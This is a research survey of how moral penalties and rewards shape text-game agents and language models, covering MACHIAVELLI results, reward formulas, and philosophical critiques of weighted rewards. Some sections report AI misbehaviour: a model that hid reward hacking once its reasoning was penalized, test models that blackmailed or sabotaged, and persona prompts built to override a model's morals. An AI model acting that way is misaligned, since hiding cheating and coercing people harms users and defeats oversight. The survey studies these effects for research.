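Here hₖ is 1 if a classifier's score for harm k passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies throughout training, so the agent can look for ways to earn points without taking flagged actions.

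When Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents of this kind for their comparison, they used weights of 1, 1 and 2 and thresholds of −3, −3 and −8. If the thresholds are log-odds, the usual raw output of a classifier, a threshold of −3 flags any action with at least a 5% chance of being harmful, and a threshold of −8 flags nearly everything. The penalty would therefore be easy to trigger, but it is mild. Under softmax at T = 1, a penalty of 1 divides an action's odds by 2.7 and a penalty of 2 divides them by 7.4, which is much weaker than the near-ban in Jiminy Cricket.

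### How the mixture works

The method of Mujtaba and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a separate Q-learning agent on each of the ten games for 50,000 steps, with points as the only reward, and then freeze it.
2. Train one classifier for each attribute, such as killing or deception, on scenes and actions from games outside the test set. The classifier is a small language model called ModernBERT.
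3. During play, turn the frozen action values into probabilities, P_task, by softmax.
4. Apply a second softmax to the classifier's outputs, with the sign reversed, so that actions likely to involve the attribute get a low probability. This gives P_moral.
5. Average the two with mixing share α, and choose an action from the result.

Because the classifier outputs log-odds, the fourth step makes P_moral proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that an action involves killing. This ratio is the odds that the action does not involve killing. Suppose the estimates in the Renfrew scene are 90% for shooting, 20% for grabbing the rifle and 10% for the kick. The odds are then 0.11, 4 and 9, so the moral policy shoots less than 1% of the time. If the task policy shoots 80% of the time, an equal mixture of the two policies still shoots about 40% of the time.

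The same formula can make the moral policy strongly prefer one action over another when both are almost certainly harmless. Suppose one action has a 5% chance of involving a killing and the other a 0.7% chance. The odds that they don't involve one are 19 to 1 and 142 to 1, so the moral policy picks the second action 88% of the time. If the agent needed the first action to win, steering it toward the second loses points without preventing any harm. A penalty with a threshold above 5% would affect neither action.

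The classifiers raise many false alarms, despite an average accuracy of 88.8% and recall of 89.6%. Their average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged actions that are real violations, is only 24.4%. Violations are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces more false alarms than correct flags. The scores imply that about one in nine actions flagged by the killing classifier involves a killing, and that about one in 75 flagged by the fairness classifier is unfair. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed violation riskier than excessive caution.

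### Points lost and violations avoided

The main results, averaged over the ten games, are:

| Agent | Points | Total violations | Power | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162 | 164 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalty during training | 27.65 | 106 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 | 104 | 92 |
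| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 101 | 79 |
| Mixture, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 90 | 74 | 71 |
| Mixture, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 50 | 65 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 30 | 34 |

Penalizing violations during training gives a better trade-off between game points and total violations than mixing in a moral policy afterward, although Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their mixing method behaves more ethically. They cite a 62-point drop in total violations at α = 0.5, but that mixture loses nearly half of the game points. The penalty during training achieves a 56-point drop and keeps 93% of the game points. At α = 0.2, the mixture matches the penalized agent's total violations but earns only 19.2 game points, compared with 27.65 for the penalized agent.

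In the main experiment, each agent steers away from a single attribute and the totals are averages over those agents, so they may slightly understate what the mixture can achieve. An agent that steered away from every violation might do better. Mujtaba and colleagues tried pairs of attributes at α = 0.5, which lowered total violations to 97 and points to 14.1, so the gain from targeting a second attribute was small.

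The large drop in score from mixing is to be expected, because averaging two policies is equivalent to letting the moral policy make each choice with probability α. Suppose an achievement takes ten particular choices in a row, the task policy always makes the right one, and the moral policy picks at random among four options. The agent then has about a 20% chance of reaching the achievement at α = 0.2 and a 1% chance at α = 0.5. An agent that trains with a penalty can learn another route, but a frozen agent can't adapt when the moral policy diverts it from the only route it has learned.

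### Steering in the wrong direction

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the points-only agents with the classifiers' sign flipped, so that the mixture favoured violations. This experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, is close to a control for how much of the fall in violations comes from the classifiers' moral judgement.

| α | Violations, steering away from them | Violations, steering towards them | Points, steering away | Points, steering towards |
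|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.4 | 101.8 | 109.3 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

Without steering, these agents scored 162. At α = 0.2, steering them *towards* violations lowered the total by 54, and steering them away lowered it by 56, so nearly all of the improvement at this setting comes from disturbing the trained policy rather than from the direction of steering. Direction matters more at α = 0.8, where the gap is 13 points, but that is still small compared with the drop from 162. Mujtaba and colleagues write that steering towards violations raised them less in these agents than in penalized ones, but it did not raise the total at all.

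One possible reason is that a few games dominate the average. The points-only agent's killing score has a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games. Nine games at about 100 and one at about 700 would produce those figures. At α = 0.5 the standard deviation is only 22, so the extreme scores have gone. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the spread to games that tie points to unethical acts. Loops could also contribute. Their playthrough viewer shows that agents sometimes circle between scenes, and an agent adds to its total each time it passes through a harmful one. Any random interruption would break the loop, whether the classifier behind it favoured good or bad conduct.

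The significance tests support a reduction for most attributes, but not for money (one of the power measures), stealing, spying or trespassing. They compare the mixture with the unsteered agent, so they can't separate the effect of moral steering from the effect of simply disturbing the task policy. A direct test would mix the task policy with a uniformly random one at the same values of α.

### Control over single attributes

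The method does better when it aims to reduce one kind of wrong. At α = 1, the killing score is 50, compared with 102 for the agent penalised during training. The corresponding scores are 47 and 114 for intending harm, and 65 and 98 for deception. The direction of steering clearly matters here, since at α = 0.8 the points-only agent scores 71 for deception when steered away from it and 159 when steered towards it.

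No single agent achieved all the low scores in the α = 1 row. The killing score comes from an agent steered away from killing, and the deception score from another steered away from deception. An agent at α = 1 also ignores everything it learned in training, which is why it earns no more points than random play. At α = 0.5, where training still has some influence, the killing score is 101, about the same as with the penalty, but the deception score is still lower (79 against 98).

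Small differences between these scores mean little because each agent played each game only ten times. The killing score rose from 90 at α = 0.4 to 101 at α = 0.5 before falling again. For physical harm at α = 0.5 and α = 1, the paper reports scores of 85 and 62 in the main results but 104 and 91 in the significance tests.

The comparison on single attributes also favours the mixture, because the artificial conscience penalizes immorality in general. A conscience trained to avoid only killing might have done much better on killing. The mixture's practical advantage is that it needs no such training. A designer can switch from discouraging killing to discouraging deception between games, and the classifiers work in games they have never seen. But subtracting a penalty from the frozen action values would need no retraining either, and would not set a minimum on the chance of killing. Mujtaba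 and colleagues compared their mixture only with a penalty applied during training, so their results don't show that averaging is the best way to steer a frozen agent.

Whoever controls the steering can also use it to increase violations. Steering towards killing at α = 0.8 raised the penalized agent's killing score from 102 to 163.

### Less killing, more deception

Steering an agent on one attribute also changes others. Mujtaba and colleagues measured this with rank correlations across their steered agents, and found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. This is partly by definition, because the labelling rules also count every killing as physical harm, so an agent that stops killing improves on both.

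Agents with lower scores for killing, harm and power tended to have higher scores for deception and spying, probably because of the choices available to them. A player who has to get past a guard may be able to fight, lie or sneak by. If no option is innocent, an agent that avoids killing will lie more often, because the classifier for killing doesn't flag lies. Most people would rather the agent lied to the guard than killed him, so this needn't be a failure. But a designer who reads only the deception score would think the agent had got worse, and replacing a killing with a lie would leave total violations unchanged, because each counts once.

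Substitution may help explain why, in the original 2023 results, Swoboda and Lauwaert report that the agent with the artificial conscience did better than the unpenalized agent in ten categories but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the conscience's training data, the everyday judgements in ETHICS, didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong, or that betrayal was sometimes the better option available. The first suggestion depends on how Pan and colleagues trained the conscience, which Mujtaba and colleagues describe differently, as a model that predicts immorality, disutility and power. In their own ten games, the penalized agent deceived and trespassed much less than the unpenalized one. Whether deception increases therefore depends on which games the agent plays, as you would expect if the increase comes from the options available.

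These correlations make it hard to design a single moral policy for many attributes. Averaging the classifiers with equal weight lets the score against lying offset part of the score against killing when the agent has to choose between the two. Mujtaba and colleagues tested only equal weights and left unequal ones to future work.

### Language models on the same games

A language model can play these games without training on them, by reading each scene and naming a choice. Mujtaba and colleagues tried this with LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they told it to pursue achievements, it earned 12.84 points and had a violation score of 104. When they told it to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm, it earned 12.39 points and its violation score fell to 97. Asking the model to reason first made little difference. All these agents earned about as many points as random play, so the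 results are weak evidence of how a competent player would trade points against morals.

There are newer results from June 2026. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a page in a public collection of AI evaluations, lists scores for three more recent models on all 30 test games. The models had instructions to pursue achievements, and random play again scores 100, this time on achievements as well:

| Model | Achievements | Violations | Power | Disutility |
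|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134 | 92 | 99 | 102 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 93 | 101 | 100 |

All three models committed slightly fewer violations than random play. Sonnet also unlocked a third more achievements, so its lower violation count was not due to making less progress. The differences between the models are too small to rank them, because each model played each game only once. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* also reports that models often did no better than random play on individual categories, and that Sonnet did worse on spying. Spying is one of the milder wrongs that Mujtaba's agents committed more often when they killed less, but with one run per game, Sonnet's result could be due to chance.

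The test's design probably limits the models' performance. Each prompt contains only the current scene, so the model can't remember a promise it made three scenes earlier or plan towards an achievement over several moves. The original code also replaces any reply that lacks a choice number with a random choice, which would pull a model's scores towards 100. The reinforcement learners had the advantage of 50,000 practice steps on the same game they were tested on. In their ten games, the points-only agent unlocked about twice as many achievements as random play.

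A language model can also play a game under a moral penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent a penalty whose weight rose after violations and fell after moves without violations. Over ten runs of one game, the agent's violation rate dropped from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

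## Moral rewards in the training of language models

The language models that played MACHIAVELLI received their moral guidance in a prompt. A developer can instead train it into the model by adding a moral term to the reward. Much of the mathematics of text-game agents still applies, because a language model also chooses by softmax. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token and sampling from the softmax of the scores. Unlike a text-game agent, which starts with arbitrary values, a language model has already learned to write from a huge amount of text, and developers want to keep most of what it learned.

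### Training multiplies the odds

A model trained on reward alone can learn to produce text that scores well but is incoherent. Developers therefore often penalize it for moving away from the starting model, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wu and Lin also used to compare an agent's choices with people's.

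Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) for the probability after training, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The policy that does this best is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first expression cancels π₀ and leaves

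β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The expression is therefore highest when π = π*.

If the reward is a task reward minus λm, the moral term multiplies the odds of a harmful response against a harmless one by exp(−λm/β). This is the softmax formula from the lamp example, with β in place of the temperature and the starting model's probabilities in place of equal starting odds. Again, no finite λ reduces the probability of a harmful response to zero.

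Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, λm is 1 and β is 0.1. If the harmful response earns no extra task reward, training cuts its probability to about 1 in 2.2 million. If it earns 1.2 points more task reward than the alternative, training raises its probability to about 7%, despite the penalty. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum. In practice, a model can learn directly from a penalty only if it produces the harmful response during training.

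### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Developers commonly learn the reward from people's ratings of responses, so nobody states how much weight morality gets. Tennant and colleagues instead wrote the moral reward as a formula and used it to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the model's points, then its opponent's:

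| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns the model one more point in the current round, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous moves, and asked for the action that would earn the highest score. It used neutral labels for the actions and did not name the game, so that the model would be less likely to repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent was either a second language model in training or Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move.

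They compared four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of ξ for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise zero.
- **Utilitarian:** the two players' points added together.
- **Game plus deontological:** the model's own points, minus ξ for the same breach.

The penalty ξ does the work of λm. Only the fourth reward sets a norm against the model's own points, while the utilitarian reward gives the opponent's points the same weight as the model's. Counting only the current round, the formula for the best policy predicts that training multiplies the odds of cooperating by these factors:

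| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game | exp(−1/β) | exp(−1/β) |
| Deontological | exp(ξ/β) | 1 |
| Utilitarian | exp(2/β) | exp(2/β) |
| Game plus deontological | exp((ξ − 1)/β) | exp(−1/β) |

The combined reward favours cooperation with a cooperator only if ξ is greater than 1. After an opponent defects, the purely deontological reward is zero for both actions, so it does not change the model's original behaviour.

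A learner that looks further ahead would have a selfish reason to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. It would gain 1 point by defecting once but lose 3 in the next round, when it cooperates and Tit-for-Tat defects. Cooperation with this opponent is therefore weak evidence of moral learning unless a model trained on game points behaves differently.

Tennant and colleagues found that a language model learned strategies in line with its moral rewards. In another experiment, they trained the model on game points for the first half of the episodes and on a moral reward for the rest, and it unlearned the selfish strategy it had developed.

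Some of the strategies also carried over to other games with small payoff tables. According to Tennant's own summary of *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), deontological training generalized better than utilitarian training across four such games, possibly because the deontological norm depends only on the opponent's last move, while finding the highest total payoff requires reading each new table. A model that had only learned to pick the first action would look utilitarian in the prisoner's dilemma but fail in a game where the second action gave the higher total.

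An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, doubt that this transfer shows much, because training was long and the test games resembled the training game. They also object that Tennant and colleagues rewarded only the model's output, not the reasoning behind it.

### Rewarding moral acts and moral reasoning

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Arth Singh, 2026) compared rewards for moral acts with rewards for moral reasoning. It used Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, each under four conditions: no further training, training on game points, game points plus a reward for moral acts, and game points plus a reward for moral reasoning. Both moral rewards had a weight of 0.5. In the last condition, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how well the reasoning fitted deontological principles, how good it was, whether the chosen action followed from it, and whether the trained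 model seemed to be gaming the score.

All training took place in the prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat. The tests were 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. Singh scored the actions from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, and averaged the scores, so lower is better. The models took the test once as they were and once under each of five personas meant to override their morals, such as a ruthless fictional character. The table shows how much the average score rose under the personas:

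| Training | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Game points | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Plus reward for acts | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

Both moral rewards made the largest model much harder to corrupt, by nearly the same amount. The differences for Llama are too small to establish from 30 stories. Moral training was least effective against the fictional character persona. Under that persona, the untrained 27B model scored 0.265 and the two morally trained models scored about 0.13, which was still roughly four times their normal scores. At 9B, moral training gave no protection against this persona.

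The two rewards had equal weights but were not equally strong. The judge scored every response, but the 27B model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the reward for acts had little to correct. In a follow-up run, that reward would have been positive for only 10 of 3,040 responses. A judge's scores can also vary too little to train a model. Singh cites a 2B model whose reasoning scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 across training. A reward that is the same for every response cancels out, as equal penalties did for the lamp agent.

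The follow-up used 205 stories and five training runs per condition, all with the 27B model. Singh added personas to a quarter of the training episodes but used the named fictional characters only in the test. As a control, Singh trained one model with the same personas but random rewards.

| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise under personas | Score as a named character |
|---|---|---|---|
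| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Reward for acts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

Random rewards had no effect, as the formula predicts, because on average they favour no response over any other. Exposure to hostile personas in training is therefore not enough by itself. The result for moral acts is harder to explain, because such a rare reward should have changed little. Singh suggests that a few well-directed rewards may be enough, but acknowledges that any equally rare reward might have had the same effect. The follow-up also included no model trained with the personas on game points alone.

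Singh reproduced much of the effect without further training by adding a single fixed pattern to the untrained model's internal activity. This recovered 83% of the average protection, but only 29% of the protection against the fictional character.

Moral training improved the 27B model's choices in Singh's stories but reduced its accuracy on ETHICS, a standard set of moral labels used to train the Jiminy Cricket classifier. On 200 ETHICS questions, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 66.5% under both moral rewards. Its answers remained readable, so the drop reflected a change in its judgements. The 9B model's accuracy rose slightly.

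It is also unclear whose morality the model learned. Singh did not check the judge's scores against human judgements, and the story scores came from a single research group that did not measure agreement between annotators. A model could earn a high reasoning score by writing at length, hedging or naming ethical theories, without making better choices. The score for matching action to reasoning discourages the crudest forms of this but does not rule it out.

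### A penalty on what the model writes

Google has published an example of the opposite mistake, punishing a model for what its reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. The error occurred in a small training run that was not part of any released model.

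Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card. Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are proportional to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by about 10%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

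The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a model works honestly 50% of the time, takes a shortcut and says so 44% of the time, and takes one silently 6% of the time. The task reward multiplies the weight of both kinds of shortcut by 5, and a penalty on the reasoning divides the weight of the open kind by 10. After training, the model works honestly 49% of the time, takes open shortcuts 22% of the time and takes silent ones 29%. It cheats about as often as before, but now hides more than half of its cheating.

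A penalty reduces whatever it is applied to, which in Google's run was words about shortcuts. The text-game classifiers missed many wrongs too, but the penalty in those games at least did not teach the agent to hide them. Penalizing reasoning also takes away one way for people monitoring the model to catch misbehavior.

### Moral training that carries over

Training can also improve a model's behavior on a test without changing it much elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. At first, the model did one of these things in 22% of cases.

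They began by training it on about 10,000 examples resembling the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on cases like the tests did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

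In another set of examples, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The assistant faced no temptation itself and only had to give a thoughtful answer. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these examples did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and better in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered most. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

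Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples instead of rewarding it. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also tried selecting examples with Anthropic's existing preference model, which scores responses for use as a reward. That worked worse than using a language model as judge, probably because the preference model's scores were a poor measure of good conduct in these situations. A reward based on those scores would presumably have had the same fault.

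The effect of alignment training also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but developed different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The formula for the best policy predicts something like this, since the same reward multiplies different starting odds in each model.

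Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training environments encouraged it. Good ethical advice may change the model's initial odds of cheating, but a reward for cheating will still multiply those odds.

### Sampling temperature and moral choices

After training, whoever runs the model can often set the sampling temperature. If the moral choice depends on a single token, the odds at temperature T equal the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 1 to 99 for a harmful answer at T = 1 become about 1 to 9,800 at T = 0.5 and about 1 to 10 at T = 2.

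Yes-or-no moral answers seem to follow this rule. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a 2026 paper on how models turn a moral stance into a verdict, compared the probabilities computed inside two open models with how often the models gave each answer. With the temperature set to T = 1, the value that best fitted the answers was 1.00 for one model and 0.90 for the other. The paper also estimates a separate scale for how sharply a model's moral stance affects its scores for "yes" and "no", so two models at the same temperature can differ greatly in how decisive they are.

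The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because temperature applies to each token and not to the decision as a whole. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 40% of the time, "No" 35% and "Sorry" 25%, and that it always complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. At T = 1 it refuses 60% of the time. At T = 0 it always picks the most probable token, "Sure", so it always complies.

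Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the effect of temperature depends heavily on the model. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports the largest effects, in a scenario about insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature, while a Mistral model broke the rules at every temperature. Violations by DeepSeek and Qwen models rose about tenfold or more with temperature. For one model, the violation rate varied by up to 48 percentage points across temperatures, compared with 3 to 10 points between repeated runs at the same temperature. Softmax would produce roughly this pattern if refusal scored far above trading in the three models that always refused, moderately above it in the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and below it in the Mistral model.

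Temperature had less effect in other tests. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B compared 15 countries on six traits, and lowering the temperature from 1 to values between 0 and 0.8 moved a country's rank by about half a place or less on average. A ranking averages over many answers, so it can stay the same while each answer becomes noisier. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the consistency of models' individual moral answers fell quickly as temperature rose, although the models kept the same order.

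Lower temperatures did not always make models safer. A study of 14 models playing a teacher (*EMNLP*, 2025) found that temperature had little effect on the quality of their moral reasoning. When prompts nudged the models towards harmful content, some produced less of it at higher temperatures, some did not change, and a few varied erratically.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee consistency either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested ten model configurations on 100 scenarios, three times each. The verdict changed on up to seven scenarios per configuration, and some variation remained even at a temperature of zero. Anthropic's interface did not allow that setting when the model used extended reasoning. None of these studies varied the weight of a moral reward in training together with the sampling temperature, so there is no direct measurement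 of how far one can make up for the other in a language model.

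## Whether one weighted number can stand for moral judgement

An agent that learns from r − λm handles every moral question by subtracting a weighted measure of moral wrong, λm, from the task reward, r. Some prominent researchers hold that a single reward is enough for any goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to four of them, quotes their claim that a reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". That claim is correct, but moral judgement may not be a weighted combination. Treating it as one assumes that task reward and moral wrong can be measured in the same unit, that enough reward can make up for any wrong, and that separate wrongs can be added together.

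### What a weighted sum assumes

Cullity (2018), in *Weighing Reasons*, describes a similar model from philosophy, the "Simple Picture", in which facts count for or against an action with different weights, the weights add up, and a person ought to do whatever has the most support. Everything weighed in this model is a reason, but a point in *Zork I* is not obviously a reason to do anything.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. They can accept a shared unit if the task reward measures well-being, as it might for a robot that delivers medicine. They would then set λ by estimating how much good a point of reward does and how much harm the wrong act does. None of the weights in the text-game experiments came from such an estimate.

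Utilitarians can accept that a large enough benefit justifies any harm. Duty-based (deontological) theories judge acts by rules, some of which hold whatever the consequences. Pluralists recognize several basic considerations, such as keeping promises and preventing suffering. They might accept breaking a promise to save a life but not to raise a game score.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* also considers the possibility that some reasons are incommensurable. Suppose you cannot say whether keeping a promise to a friend matters more than spending the day helping strangers. If the two mattered exactly equally, one extra minute of help would make helping matter more. If it doesn't, they are not equal, yet neither outweighs the other. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because if two numbers are not equal, one must be larger.

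Adding up wrongs also gives odd results. If a lie has a moral score of 1 and a killing 1,000, then 1,001 lies count as worse than a killing. A utilitarian would agree only if the lies together did more harm than the killing. Many duty-based and pluralist thinkers would deny that any number of trivial lies could be as bad as a killing.

### Why a very large weight is not a prohibition

Balogh proved that if task values are bounded, a large enough penalty stops an argmax agent from choosing a forbidden action when a permitted one is available. The agent then behaves as a rule would require, provided it knows what each action will do.

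When actions carry a risk of killing someone, none of the following penalties works like an ordinary rule against killing. Suppose the penalty for a killing is a million points, and a drive to the shops has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The drive then has an expected penalty of 1 point, and the agent goes if the trip is worth 2. With a penalty of a billion, the expected penalty is 1,000 points and the agent stays at home. With an infinite penalty, every action that carries the slightest risk has a value of minus infinity, so the agent cannot rank these actions.

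A penalty in the reward also makes the agent minimize its own wrongs over time. Suppose a driverless lorry with failing brakes will hit two people at the next step unless it swerves now and hits one. With a penalty of λ per killing and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total penalty is λ for swerving and 1.8λ for carrying on, so the lorry swerves at every positive λ. Some duty-based theories forbid killing one person to save two, and no value of λ in the reward produces that prohibition. A penalty applied at the moment of choice can rule out the swerve, because it counts only the killing that the present action causes.

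### Which moral words apply to a reward

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik ask when a reinforcement learner's behaviour counts as moral at all. Metanormative theory studies the concepts that different standards of conduct share, whether the standard is morality, law or self-interest. They distinguish several kinds:

- Deontic categories, such as right, wrong and forbidden, apply to actions and have no degrees.
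- Evaluative categories, such as good, bad and better, have degrees and allow for neutral cases.
- Fittingness categories, such as justified and appropriate, apply to responses. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly. Someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not, although the donation is the same.
- Reasons are facts that count for or against an action.

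A reward has degrees, so it cannot itself mean "forbidden" or "justified". It could represent a reason or an amount of goodness, but neither fits well. Several reasons usually bear on one action, and Knoks and Slavkovik expect reasons to be more than numbers that can always be added together. As an amount of goodness, a single reward allows only one respect in which an action is good or bad, but going for a run is good for your health and bad for your comfort.

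If one reward function represents morality alone, the policy that maximizes it is the morally best one, and an action is right if it belongs to that policy. On this view, there is no principled basis for calling behaviour moral without a separate moral reward function.

The *Pac-Man* agent that switches between two policies fails this test. Its "constrained" reward, learned from players who spared the ghosts, is also positive for eating dots and clearing the board, and negative for getting caught. Knoks and Slavkovik list the learned values in an order that assigns −0.97 to getting caught and −0.23 to eating a frightened ghost, but they then assign −0.97 to eating ghosts. On either reading, the reward mixes playing well with sparing ghosts, so it doesn't separate rationality from morality. The formula r − λm is less open to this criticism because the designer keeps m separate. However, the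 agent maximizes the total, so its policy is morally best only if it is also best by m alone.

They prefer the later designs of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which rank several values in order. The agent maximizes the highest value first and uses lower ones to choose among the remaining options. Using several reward functions leaves room for several moral reasons, but the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other cases a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. Neither a fixed ranking nor a fixed λ can handle weights that depend on context in this way, but Tucker (2022) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that a model of weighing can.

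The ranking also includes "achievement", the agent's own task, which is never first but may rank above some moral values. Knoks and Slavkovik object that achievement is a matter of self-interest, so an agent that ranks it above a moral value sometimes learns to act immorally. If achievement always came last, the agent would pick the moral policy that does best at the task. Their objection depends on treating the reward as the agent's own interest, which they do for illustration. A delivery robot has no obvious interest in delivering, and if it carries medicine, the delivery matters morally.

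Their test also concerns form. In *Cake or Death*, an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is "ethical". Baking earns 1 point in one state, killing earns 3 in the other, and the best policy is to ask which state it is in and act accordingly. Knoks and Slavkovik find the moral theory odd but count the separate ethical reward as a strength. Moral terms therefore apply to an agent that passes the test, but its conduct may still be bad.

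### The reply for useful constraints

Builders of these systems can reply that constraining an agent's behaviour is useful whether or not the agent has moral reasons. A pedestrian benefits when a car brakes, no matter how its designer set the rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik accept much of this, writing that even very simple agents can hurt people, that designers should minimize such harm, and that their own criterion should not be decisive.

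The reply is convincing where the designer has foreseen the situation and can test the behaviour. It is weaker in new situations, where an agent that avoided harm for an irrelevant reason may stop avoiding it. The agent can also justify a decision only by reporting that it maximized the reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a design like Dargasz's, in which a moral judge teaches the agent reasons and their priorities. Such an agent can cite the reason it acted on, but its priorities are fixed, which creates the same problem with context as ranking values does.

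### Belief in several moral theories

Weights are also needed within morality, because people disagree about which moral theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an agent a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory, with the credences adding up to 1. If Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is the theory's score for what the agent does, the simplest method is to maximize

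R = Σ CᵢWᵢ

They tested this in a small grid world where a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism scores diverting −1 and doing nothing −X. Deontology, which here objects only to harm the agent causes, scores them −1 and 0. If the credence in utilitarianism is p, the agent should divert when pX exceeds 1. With equal credence in the two theories, X must be above 2.

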